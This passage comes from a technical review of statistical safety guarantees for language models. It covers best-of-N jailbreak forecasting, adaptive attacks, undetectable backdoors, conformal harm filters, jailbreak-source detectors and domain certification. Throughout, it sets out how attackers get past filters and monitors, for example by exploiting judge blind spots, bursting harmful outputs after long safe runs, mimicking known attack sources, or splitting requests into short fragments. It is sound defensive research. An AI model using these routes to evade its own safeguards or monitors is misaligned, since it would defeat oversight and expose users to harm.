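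*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports the effect of this variation in two Llama 2 models. At most temperature settings, a single response was harmful for about 20% of requests. The share of requests with at least one harmful response in 49 tries rose with temperature, because more requests went from practically no chance of a harmful response to a small chance.

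Chouldechova and colleagues also criticise a published comparison that credited one attack with an 89% success rate and a rival with 31%. The first attack could pick the best of 392 responses to each request, while the second got only one. If each response had a 1% chance of success, repetition alone would give the first attack a success rate of about 98%. In their own experiment, they sent 160 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B Chat up to 50 times each at a high temperature, and succeeded on 83% of them. The best attack in an earlier study had reached 88%, though with a different judge. They point out that many of the 160 requests were hardly harmful, so neither figure is strong evidence about serious misuse.

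### SABER: forecasting success after many tries

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, offer a way to forecast success over many tries from a smaller number. Their method, SABER, assumes that θ varies between requests according to a Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to

θᵃ⁻¹ (1 − θ)ᵇ⁻¹

It also assumes that repeated tries at one request are independent and all have the same θ. The share of requests still unbroken after N tries is then approximately

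Γ(a + b)/Γ(b) × N⁻ᵃ

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The first factor doesn't depend on N, so a tester who has measured the unbroken share after n tries can multiply it by (n/N)ᵃ to forecast the share after N. The exponent a reflects how many requests have success chances close to zero. Across the experiments it ranged from 0.15 to 1.44. At the low end, ten times as many tries leaves 71% of the surviving requests unbroken, and at the high end only 4%. (The paper's discussion of how many tries an attacker needs has this relationship backwards in one place, where it links a small a with rapid growth in risk.)

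Feng and colleagues tested 12 combinations of three automated attacks, two target models and two judges on 159 requests from HarmBench. They made 10,000 tries at each request to establish the true success rates, then used 100 of those tries to forecast the success rate after 1,000 tries. The average error was 1.66 percentage points.

A simpler method, which treats each request's observed success rate as its true θ, was off by 12.04 points. It assumes that a request unbroken after 100 tries will never break, but a request with θ = 0.3% has a 74% chance of staying unbroken through 100 tries and only a 5% chance through 1,000.

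For one attack on GPT-4.1-mini, the fitted distribution implies that the first try succeeds on about 15% of requests. The measured success rate after 1,000 tries was 93%. A second attack had a higher success rate on the first try, but the first attack overtook it after about 15 tries, and the second reached only 75% after 1,000. A developer who ranked the two attacks by a single try would have defended against the one that succeeds less often over many tries.

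Nine of the 12 forecasts were too low, one by six points, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge that SABER tends to underestimate risk. Their confidence intervals depend on the Beta assumption. In their goodness-of-fit tests, nine combinations passed, one was marginal and two failed, apparently because too many requests broke almost always or almost never. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), which applied the method to a different attack, found the same two-peaked pattern and concluded that a single Beta distribution could not represent it.

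Requests that can never break are a harder problem. A Beta distribution assigns no probability to θ = 0, so SABER's forecast always rises towards 100%. Feng and colleagues describe a variant in which a share of requests has θ = 0 and success levels off below 100%. However, 100 tries can hardly distinguish a request with θ = 0 from one with θ = 0.01%, which withstands all 100 tries 99% of the time but breaks within 10,000 tries 63% of the time. Both versions may therefore fit the data a tester can realistically collect, yet give very different forecasts for a very persistent attacker. The experiments checked forecasts only up to 1,000 tries.

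The fitted values are also specific to the requests, attack, model and judge that produced them, as Feng and colleagues stress. In SABER, each try is independent of the last, so the attacker never learns from earlier tries.

### When each prompt depends on earlier responses

The zero-failure bound multiplies n equal factors of 1 − p, one for each independent draw from D. An adaptive adversary reads each response before choosing the next prompt, so the prompt xₜ is neither independent of the earlier results nor distributed according to D. Once the adversary has seen t − 1 responses and picked xₜ, the chance of a harmful response is q(xₜ) rather than p.

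Some guarantees explicitly exclude this case. *Conformal Language Modeling* (2023), which calibrates sets of generated answers, assumes independent prompts from a fixed distribution and rules out dialogue in which successive prompts depend on each other. C³LLM's adaptive conversations avoid the problem only because the rule that generates them is fixed in advance.

An artificial example shows how little we can infer about such an adversary from the harm rate. Suppose every prompt in D ends with 40 random bits, and a model responds harmfully only if those bits match a secret pattern. The harm rate is 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one in 1.1 trillion. A test of a billion prompts would miss the pattern 99.9% of the time. The tester would need about 3.3 trillion prompts for a 95% chance of finding it, which would take more than a century at 1,000 prompts a second.

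The model therefore passes any feasible random test, and the limits computed from these tests are correct. After a billion harmless responses, the upper limit on the harmful-response rate is three in a billion, and the true rate is far lower. But anyone who knows the pattern can use it to get a harmful response every time.

An attacker who doesn't know the pattern is no better off than the tester, as long as the harmless responses reveal nothing about it. But if each harmless response reveals how many of the 40 bits were right, the attacker can change one bit at a time, keep the changes that raise the count, and reach the pattern within 41 prompts. The judge gives every prompt the same label as before, so p and every q(x) are unchanged. A test that only counts harmful responses therefore can't distinguish this model from the original, which withstands billions of guesses. Real chatbots rarely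 reveal so much, but their refusals and partial answers can still contain clues.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

### Triggers that no test can find

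Someone who trains a model can make a secret trigger much harder to find than a 40-bit one. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan-application classifier. The bank can check the classifier's accuracy on a random sample of its customers, but this reveals little about inputs that are rare in the sample's distribution. The company could secretly sell customers a small change to their applications, such as to a few digits of the loan amount, that guarantees approval.

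Goldwasser and colleagues prove that such a backdoor can be undetectable, in two senses. Their first construction works for any classifier and uses digital signatures, a cryptographic method for proving who wrote a message. Without the secret key, no efficient algorithm limited to sending inputs and reading outputs can find an input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. Adaptive testing therefore fails as well as random testing. Even someone who has seen backdoored inputs can't make a new one without the key.

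The second construction hides the backdoor even from a tester who can inspect all the weights and the training data. The proof covers only two simple kinds of model, and both constructions rely on standard assumptions that no efficient algorithm can solve certain mathematical problems.

These results concern classifiers, not chatbots, and they assume a dishonest trainer. They do not show that ordinary models contain such triggers, but they do show that passing clean tests does not, in general, establish that a model has none. A backdoored classifier must look normal on D, so the backdoored inputs must have almost no probability under D. A bound on the average over D is therefore least informative about those inputs.

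### Can a prompt always bring out rare behaviour?

A model may also have dangerous prompts that nobody planted. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under certain assumptions, some prompt brings out a behaviour, however rare it is to begin with.

They score every sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) and write the model's distribution over text as a mixture,

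P = w P₋ + (1 − w) P₊

where P₋ is a badly behaved component with a small weight w, and P₊ is a well-behaved one. A prompt s changes the weights by Bayes' rule. The odds of the bad component become

w/(1 − w) × P₋(s)/P₊(s)

so text that P₋ is much more likely to produce than P₊ shifts the model towards P₋.

The theorem makes two further assumptions. The average score of P₋ must stay below some negative ceiling whatever the prompt. And the two components must remain distinguishable: in text sampled from P₋, each new sentence must add more than some fixed amount d, on average, to the logarithm of P₋(s)/P₊(s). Then there is a prompt of

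[ln(1/w) + ln(1/t) + ln 4] / d

sentences that brings the whole model's average score down to less than t above the ceiling.

The prompt length an attacker needs grows only with the logarithm of 1/w. With d = 5 and t = 0.1, a bad component with a weight of one in a billion needs about five sentences. If training makes the component a thousand times rarer, the attacker needs only 1.4 more sentences. A tester who draws prompts at random would need a thousand times as many to detect it.

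Any distribution can be split into two components, so the mixture alone assumes very little. The other two assumptions are much stronger. Suppose a model makes a harmful slip in 0.1% of its responses, independently of the prompt and of everything it has written before. Harm has a positive probability, but no prompt can raise it above 0.1%. The theorem doesn't apply to this model because it has no component that stays bad after every prompt. The theorem fits a model that behaves as if it contained a persistent bad character that the right context can bring out. Wolf and colleagues cite evidence that language models contain something like this, but leave the question of how real models are composed to future work.

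The proof also shows only that a prompt exists, and it constructs that prompt by sampling from P₋, which an attacker can't access. In experiments on Llama 2 13B chat, Wolf and colleagues used a version of the model trained to behave badly as a stand-in for P₋, and prompts of a few sentences changed the original model's behaviour. Their estimates of w ranged from about one in 66 million to one in 11 trillion, and most were far too small to detect with a test that counts failures. But the stand-in is not a true component of the model, and the behaviours they tested, such as agreeableness and hostility to immigration, are very different from giving usable instructions for a weapon. The scores also apply to the next sentence rather than to a complete answer.

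Wolf and colleagues extend the theorem to some common safeguards. With a protective system prompt, the length at which an attack is guaranteed to work grows roughly in proportion to the length of the system prompt. Choosing the best of m responses adds only ln(m)/d sentences to the attack. In a conversation, the model's own well-behaved replies counteract the attacker's text, so the attacker needs more text in total. A strict limit on prompt length could therefore protect a model in theory. These results are consistent with a bound on p, since the attack prompts can have practically no probability under D.

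### Treating attackers as a distribution

A statistician could object that adversaries need no special treatment. An attack program that makes random choices is a random process, and so is hiring red teamers at random from a pool. The tester can run many campaigns, count each as one trial, as Kaur does, and compute a Clopper–Pearson limit on the fraction that succeed, even if the attackers adapt within a campaign.

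Chouldechova and colleagues base their account of red teaming on this idea. In their view, an attack success rate estimates a quantity that testers should define with a "probabilistic threat model", which specifies what counts as success, the distribution of the attackers' goals, and conditions such as the attackers' knowledge and resources. Several methods already work similarly. Wadhwa and colleagues certify risk over a distribution of hostile system prompts, and Zhang and colleagues suggest a fixed pool of red teamers for Conf-Guard.

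The objection is right that such bounds are valid, and they can be useful. If 300 campaigns by attackers drawn at random from a pool all fail, the tester can be 95% confident that another random campaign from the pool has at most a 1% chance of success. This bound is far more relevant to misuse than one for ordinary traffic.

But the limit applies only to that pool under those conditions, not to attackers who study the certified system and choose methods that work on it. The tester bounds the success rate of a procedure fixed before the results are known, while attackers search for the procedure with the highest success rate against this system. Testing more procedures gives limits only for the ones tested. To show with 95% confidence that each of 100 procedures succeeds at most 1% of the time, the tester needs about 760 failed campaigns for each, or 76,000 in all. Even then, the result places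 no limit on a procedure that someone invents after the release.

The model with the 40-bit trigger is an extreme case. Hired attackers who don't know the trigger will practically always fail. Hiring more of them tightens the bound on the pool's success rate but doesn't make the system any safer against someone who knows the trigger.

An average success rate across attackers also doesn't show how often the best attacker succeeds. A 1% average could mean that one attacker in 100 succeeds every time. If that attacker publishes the method, the others can copy it, and the average may approach 100% with no change to the model. Ordinary shifts in traffic are mostly unrelated to the model's weaknesses, but attackers switch to the methods that succeed against it.

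More time or money also changes the success rate. If each hired attacker gets a day, the limit applies only to one-day campaigns. SABER shows how far the success rate can rise with the number of tries alone.

The developer could instead sample real attacks from the system's own traffic, which is probably the best source available. But these attacks come from people who faced an earlier version of the system, and once the developer blocks what worked for them, they will try something else. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real adversarial traffic, so outside researchers can't compare a hired pool with real attackers.

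Kaur proves that finding no harmful responses in a test under one prompt distribution bounds the harm rate under another only if some assumption relates the two distributions. If hired attackers wrote the test prompts, the assumption would have to be that later attackers will be no better at eliciting harmful responses, and no campaign run before release can test that.

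## Guarantees that allow the prompts to change

Several methods drop the assumption that future prompts come from the tested distribution. Each needs something else in its place:

| Method | What it limits | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted conformal methods | The expected harm rate under one new distribution | How much more common each prompt has become |
| Multi-source calibration | The expected harm rate under any mix of known sources | Labelled examples from every source |
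| Adaptive conformal inference | The share of harmful responses over a long run of prompts | A correct label for every response that reaches a user |
| Anytime-valid tests | The average chance of harm so far, at every moment | Labels, plus limits on change if the result is to apply to future prompts |
| Domain certification | The probability of a given response, whatever the prompt | A second model that gives forbidden responses tiny probabilities |

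### Reweighting the calibration set

Suppose the developer knows the new prompt distribution, Q. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, showed how to reuse calibration data from D by giving each example a weight, the density ratio w(x) = Q(x)/D(x). For a harm filter, the developer picks the smallest strictness λ that satisfies

[Σ w(xᵢ) Lᵢ(λ) + w(x) B] / [Σ w(xᵢ) + w(x)] ≤ α

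where x is the new prompt. If all the weights are 1, this is the ordinary rule of conformal risk control. The expected harm rate under Q is then at most α, provided that the model and the judge stay the same and that Q never produces a prompt that D cannot produce.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on measurements of noise from aircraft wings, using intervals meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. Without a shift, ordinary intervals contained it 90.2% of the time. After the researchers resampled the test data to create a shift, this fell to 82.2%, and weighting with the true density ratio raised it to 90.8%.

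Very uneven weights make the calibration set less informative. A common approximation for its effective size is (Σw)²/Σw². Suppose the share of hostile prompts rises from 1% to 10%, so each hostile prompt has a weight of 10 and each ordinary one 0.91. A calibration set of 999 prompts, ten of them hostile, then has an effective size of about 550.

A heavily weighted new prompt also raises the left side of the rule by itself. With 999 calibration prompts and a 1% target, the filter has to refuse any prompt weighted above about 10. If an attacker always sends a prompt that makes up a millionth of D, that prompt has a weight of a million. The developer would need about 99 million calibration prompts before the filter could allow an answer to it.

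That refusal would be the right result, but the developer can compute the weight only if they know what the attacker will send. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) points out that the standard method also requires the new distribution to be fixed in advance, independently of the calibration data. An attacker who probes the filter and then picks prompts that get through breaks this condition. Researchers have extended the method to some distributions that change in response to the data, but the weights then depend on exactly how the distribution changes.

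Farinhas, Zerva and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control*, don't require the density ratio. The developer chooses weights between 0 and 1 in advance, usually higher for recent examples, and the expected loss is at most

α + B Σ w̃ᵢ TV(Z, Zⁱ)

Here w̃ᵢ is example i's weight divided by one plus the sum of all the weights, and losses lie between 0 and B. Z is the sequence of calibration examples followed by the new example, and Zⁱ is the same sequence with example i and the new example swapped. TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of Z and Zⁱ, which is zero if the examples are exchangeable.

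In one of their experiments, each example had 0.99 times the weight of the next more recent one. The weights then add up to less than 99, however much data the developer collects, so a filter with a 1% target would have to refuse everything. A factor of 0.999 allows targets down to about 0.1%, but gives old prompts more influence. If the distribution drifts by 0.001% in total variation with every prompt, the extra term is at most 0.2 percentage points with a factor of 0.99 and 2 points with 0.999.

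Farinhas and colleagues note that the true size of the extra term is usually unknown. If an attacker suddenly sends prompts unlike any in the calibration set, the term can be close to 1, which makes the guarantee useless.

### Calibrating on several sources

A developer who can't predict the next prompt distribution may still be able to list the likely ones, such as ordinary traffic and a dozen known jailbreak methods. The simplest approach is to calibrate a filter separately on each distribution and use the strictest threshold. A stricter threshold never increases the harm rate, so the expected rate is at most α for every distribution on the list, and therefore for any fixed mixture of them.

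Yang and Jin (2026), in *Multi-Distribution Robust Conformal Prediction*, give the corresponding method for prediction sets. For each possible answer, they compute one p-value per source to measure how well the answer fits that source's calibration data. They keep the answer if its largest p-value exceeds α. The set contains the true answer with probability at least 1 − α under any of the sources or any mixture of them.

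An attacker can still look for the source that the filter handles worst. A guarantee that averages over calibration sets doesn't protect against this, because the attacker chooses after seeing which threshold came out too lenient. The developer can avoid this by using PAC bounds that hold for all sources at once. With 13 sources, a 1% target and 95% confidence overall, this takes at least 554 labelled prompts per source.

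The guarantee does not cover new kinds of attack. *Multi-source conformal prediction* (2026) allows a wider range of new distributions than mixtures, but it still assumes that anything impossible under every source is also impossible under the new distribution. It describes this condition as necessary for making informative predictions without assumptions about the distribution's shape.

### Detecting attacks from a new source

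Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, try to detect when attacks no longer come from any known source. Their detector, Persist-3, uses the model's internal activations for each attack prompt, before the user sees a response:

1. For each known source, it computes a p-value, which is roughly the share of that source's calibration prompts that are at least as unusual as the new one.
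2. It averages −ln(p-value) over the last ten prompts. A high average is evidence against that source.
3. It raises an alarm when the average is above a threshold for every known source, three prompts in a row.

Requiring evidence against every source prevents an alarm each time attackers switch from one known method to another.

The main experiment used 11 attack methods and four models, and held out one method at a time as the unknown source. Each stream contained 1,000 attack prompts and switched to the held-out method halfway through. Persist-3 detected the switch in 45.8% of streams, and a version that accumulates evidence over the whole stream detected it in 64.8%. Neither raised a false alarm on any of 1,835 streams from a single known source.

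Qian and colleagues also added the detectors to two existing jailbreak filters. The better filter alone intercepted 39.7% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Persist-3 raised this to 47.1%, and the cumulative version raised it to 49.7%. Both increases assume that sending prompts for stricter review prevents the harm.

Attackers can avoid detection by staying close to a known method. A new method's detection rate had a 0.98 correlation with its distance from the nearest known source. Qian and colleagues prove that if a new source produces the same distribution of p-values as a known one, no detector that uses only those p-values can tell them apart. They also found that detection gets worse when attackers keep switching back to known methods. Every prompt in the test streams was an attack, so the results don't show how well the detectors would work in traffic that is mostly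 ordinary prompts.

### Adaptive conformal inference: adjusting after each response

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, make no assumption about how the data change. They adjust the method after every result. For a harm filter, let c be the cutoff, so that the filter lets through only responses with a risk score below c. After prompt t, the developer sets

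cₜ₊₁ = cₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

where errₜ is 1 if a harmful response got through and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. With a 1% target and a step of 0.01, each harmful response that gets through lowers the cutoff by 0.0099. Every other prompt raises it by 0.0001.

The proof takes four steps:

1. Risk scores are never negative, so if the cutoff is zero or below, the filter refuses everything. No harmful response gets through, and the cutoff rises.
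2. The cutoff can therefore fall only from a positive value, and by less than γ each time, so it never reaches −γ.
3. Adding up the first T updates cancels all the intermediate cutoffs and leaves cₜ₊₁ = c₁ + γ(αT − Σ errₜ), with t = T on the left.
4. Since the left side is above −γ, the share of prompts for which harm got through is less than α + (c₁ + γ)/(γT).

With a starting cutoff of 1, a step of 0.01 and 10,000 prompts, the last term is 1.01%. The limit for a 1% target is then about 2%, and it approaches 1% as the number of prompts grows.

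Gibbs and Candès prove a two-sided version for prediction sets, in which the error rate also cannot stay below the target. Only the upper limit carries over to a harm filter, because a filter that lets everything through may still pass no harmful responses, while a prediction set at its most lenient setting is empty and therefore always wrong.

The result holds for any sequence of prompts, including one chosen by an attacker who sees every response and knows the current cutoff. But it limits only the average harm over all responses so far. If an attacker's harmful responses all have a risk score of zero, and the cutoff starts at 1, the attacker can get 102 of them in a row before the filter starts refusing. After that, about one in 100 attempts succeeds.

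Long runs of harmless prompts make this worse unless the developer stops the cutoff from rising above 1. Without that cap, a million harmless prompts would raise the cutoff by 100, and an attacker could then get about 10,000 harmful responses in a row while the average rate of harmful responses stayed at about 1%. The proof still holds with the cap, since the cap can only make the filter stricter.

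The attacker can also make the filter refuse other users' prompts. After the 102 harmful responses, the cutoff is just below zero and takes at least 10,000 more prompts to return to 1.

The need for labels is an even greater obstacle. Before the next update, the developer must learn whether each response that reached a user was harmful. If an attacker finds a kind of harm that the judge always misses, the cutoff keeps rising and there is no limit. A judge accurate and fast enough to check each response before the user saw it would make the method unnecessary, because the developer could block whatever it flagged.

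Gibbs and Candès tested the method on stock prices, where the correct label arrives every day. They predicted how much prices would vary, with a target of 90% and a step of 0.005. A fixed method fell far below 90% for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive one stayed close to it. Their main comparison used four stocks on which the fixed method had clearly failed, but the adaptive method did well on all 12 they examined.

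A larger step corrects the average sooner but makes the cutoff swing more. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, show that tight control of the average requires such swings even when the data never change. An ideal filter with a harm rate of exactly 1% would let through 100 harmful responses in 10,000 prompts on average, with a standard deviation of about ten. To keep the total closer to 100 than that, a method has to loosen its cutoff after fewer harmful responses than expected and tighten it after more. Gui and colleagues prove that these adjustments become necessary once the permitted gap in the error rate shrinks faster than 1/√T. A developer who wants only an upper limit on harm can avoid them, because they are necessary only when the error rate must stay close to the target from both sides.

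*Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) gives bounds over shorter periods, which a long-run average can't provide. The bound for a period depends on how much the best setting changes during it. To turn this into a limit on the chance of error at each step, the developer also has to assume that this chance changes smoothly with the setting. An attacker who changes methods abruptly makes the bound for that period weak and can violate the smoothness assumption.

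### Tests that stay valid at any stopping time

Developers who monitor a model in use check the results repeatedly, so they need a test that they can stop at any time. One such test works like a series of bets against the claim that the harm rate is at least α:

1. Start with an imaginary wealth of 1.
2. Before each response, choose a stake κ between 0 and 1/(1 − α), using only earlier results.
3. After the judge labels the response, multiply the wealth by 1 + κ(α − r), where r is 1 if the response is harmful and 0 if not.
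4. Reject the claim if the wealth ever reaches 1/δ, which is 20 at 95% confidence.

If the chance of harm is at least α each time, the multiplier averages at most 1, so no betting strategy can make the wealth grow on average. A tester who stops as soon as the wealth reaches 20 therefore has an average final wealth of at most 1. Since wealth is never negative, it can reach 20 in at most 5% of tests. This is Ville's inequality, and it holds however often the tester checks.

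With the largest possible stake, each harmless response multiplies the wealth by 1/(1 − α). For a limit of 0.1%, the wealth reaches 20 after 2,995 harmless responses, the same number as in the zero-failure bound, but a single harmful response permanently reduces it to zero. With half that stake, reaching 20 takes about 5,990 harmless responses, plus about 1,390 more for each harmful response.

The calculation doesn't require identical or independent prompts, so an attacker may choose them adaptively, but the conclusion is then weaker. A wealth of 20 is evidence against the claim that the chance of harm was at least α on every prompt so far. The chance may still have been α or higher on some of those prompts, and it may be that high on the next one.

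Kotte uses a related result to bound the average chance of an error over all prompts so far. The bound holds at all times simultaneously, however the prompts change, but this generality requires a wide margin. With Kotte's settings and 95% confidence, the upper bound is about 2.8% after 3,000 error-free responses, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 4.2 million.

This limit can also stay low during a run of harmful responses that follows a long safe period. Suppose a developer keeps a filter's threshold fixed as long as the limit is at most 1%. After a million harmless responses, an attacker could get about 8,100 harmful responses in a row before the limit rose above 1%.

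### Conformal Selective Acting

In *Conformal Selective Acting*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) use such bets to decide which answers to release. Their main example is a hospital assistant that its developers retrain every week. A program checks each answer against rules about doses, drug interactions and citations, and the hospital's contract allows at most 5% of the released answers to fail.

The method keeps a separate wealth for each of 15 confidence thresholds, betting that answers above that threshold fail less often than the contract allows. It certifies a threshold when the wealth for that threshold is high enough. It always uses the most lenient certified threshold, and releases nothing if it has certified none. The required wealth is higher than 1/δ because the method tests 15 thresholds at once.

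The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the failure rate among released answers is at most

α + drift allowance + a term that shrinks roughly as 1/√N

at every moment, where N is the number of released answers. The guarantee requires the developer to update the model only between rounds. Failures must also become more common, or at least not less common, as the confidence threshold is relaxed. Finally, the drift allowance must cover how much the failure rates really change, and no developer can know this in advance when the change comes from an attacker.

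The experiments measured task errors, not harmful responses, and used fixed answer checkers that the theory treats as correct. On eight benchmarks in areas such as medicine, law and mathematics, the models' error rates were 5% to 34%. The method stayed within its target in all 480 test streams. At the main targets, which ranged from 5% to 25%, it released about 53% of answers on average. It also stayed within its targets in five experiments that retrained the model during the test, and it released at least half of the answers in each.

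Khosravi and Huo then rearranged the questions in two benchmarks into 16 difficult orders. The method exceeded its target in none of the 160 streams, but in nine of the 16 settings it released no answers. This contradicts the abstract, which describes the method as the only one tested that both met the target and avoided total refusal in every setting. Adaptive conformal inference, which guarantees only a long-run average over all prompts, never refused everything but exceeded the target in 135 of the 160 streams. The test was "adversarial" only in how it ordered existing questions, and no attacker wrote new ones.

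Harm targets would also be much harder to certify than these error targets. The method sets its stake roughly in proportion to the margin it has observed so far. For a 0.1% target at δ = 5%, the published formula gives a stake of about 0.001, and certification would take about 6.2 million released answers even with no failures. The largest possible stake would reduce this to about 6,200, but one failure would end the bet.

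### Kotte's transfer tests

Kotte calibrated filters on one dataset and used them on another, again measuring task errors. For example, a filter calibrated for finding names in news reports was used on social media posts or Wikipedia. The target was an error rate of at most 10% among released answers, while the models' error rates on the new data were 40% to 84%.

Ordinary conformal risk control missed the target in 14 of 16 transfers, as did the adaptive method at each of seven step sizes. The few successes came from releasing almost no answers. A monitor that used labels for every answer, including those it withheld, had no violations, but its average refusal rate on these transfers was 100% to two decimal places.

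The adaptive result should be read with caution because the update rule Kotte prints reverses Gibbs and Candès's rule. After an error, it lowers the confidence required to release an answer instead of raising it. If the code does the same, the experiment isn't a fair test of adaptive conformal inference. A correct version could still have missed the target, because it controls errors as a share of all prompts, counting refusals as correct, rather than as a share of released answers. Kotte's refusal floor implies that any method that met the target would have had to withhold at least a third of the answers in every transfer.

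The monitor was useful on easier data. In one task, extracting information into a fixed format, it released 65% of answers, none of which were wrong. In another, with a loose target of 40%, it released 97%, of which about 26% were wrong.

Kotte argues that the monitor succeeds because it gets labels for withheld answers, and offers a proof that no method without them can guarantee the target under arbitrary change. In the proof, an adversary waits for the first released answer and makes it wrong, so the error rate among released answers is 100%. But the same adversary defeats a method that gets labels for every answer, since that method must also decide whether to release an answer before its label is available. Labels for withheld answers let a method learn about the prompts without exposing users to errors. They protect against errors on later prompts only if those prompts resemble the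 earlier ones closely enough.

### Limits that hold for every prompt

The last approach makes no assumption about prompts. *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) considers chatbots with a narrow purpose, such as answering health questions. Its method limits how likely such a chatbot is to give any particular off-topic response, whatever the prompt.

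Their method, VALID, uses two models. The main model, L, is a capable language model that an attacker may be able to manipulate. The guide model, G, is a small one that the developer trains only on text from the chatbot's subject. G computes the probability of a response without seeing the prompt, so no prompt can influence it. VALID then works as follows:

1. Sample a response y from L, given the user's prompt x.
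2. Compare L(y|x), the probability that L gives this response, with G(y).
3. Release y if L(y|x) is at most 2ᵏᴺ × G(y), where N is the number of tokens in y and the developer chooses k.
4. Otherwise, sample again, up to T times in all. If VALID accepts none of the samples, refuse.

If M is the complete system, then for every prompt x

M(y|x) ≤ T × 2ᵏᴺ × G(y)

The guarantee holds because VALID releases y only when L(y|x) is at most 2ᵏᴺ × G(y). Each attempt therefore produces and releases y with at most that probability, and there are at most T attempts. A jailbreak can make L more likely to write a forbidden response, but VALID rejects the response if its probability exceeds the limit.

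Emde and colleagues illustrate the comparison with a model that gives each token of a response a probability of 0.1. The guide gives each token 0.05 if the response is on topic and 0.01 if it is off topic. With k = 2, VALID accepts the on-topic response and rejects the off-topic one. With one attempt, the probability that the system gives that off-topic response is at most about one in 10⁷⁰ for any prompt if the response is 50 tokens long, and at most 4% if it is a single token.

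The formula holds for any guide, but it is useful only if the guide gives forbidden responses very low probabilities. This is plausible when "forbidden" means off topic. In the medical experiment, the researchers trained a guide with 184 million parameters on medical questions and answers. The forbidden examples were answers about other subjects, such as geography. They set k so that VALID would reject 10% of on-topic responses. A dangerous dose in an otherwise ordinary medical answer would be much harder to exclude, because a guide trained on medical text may give that answer a fairly high probability.

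The limit also applies to only one exact response, while an attacker who wants instructions for a weapon doesn't care about the wording. The probability of getting any forbidden response is at most the sum of the limits for all of them. In the example, the guide could give the same probability to as many as 10¹⁰⁰ responses of 50 tokens, so a limit of one in 10⁷⁰ for each may not keep the sum below 1. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute this sum in practice. They instead check the largest limit over a finite set of forbidden responses, which doesn't cover those outside the set.

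An attacker can therefore look for a harmful response to which the guide assigns a high probability, perhaps one written in the style of a medical abstract. The attacker could also ask for the information a few words at a time, since the limits for short responses are much weaker.
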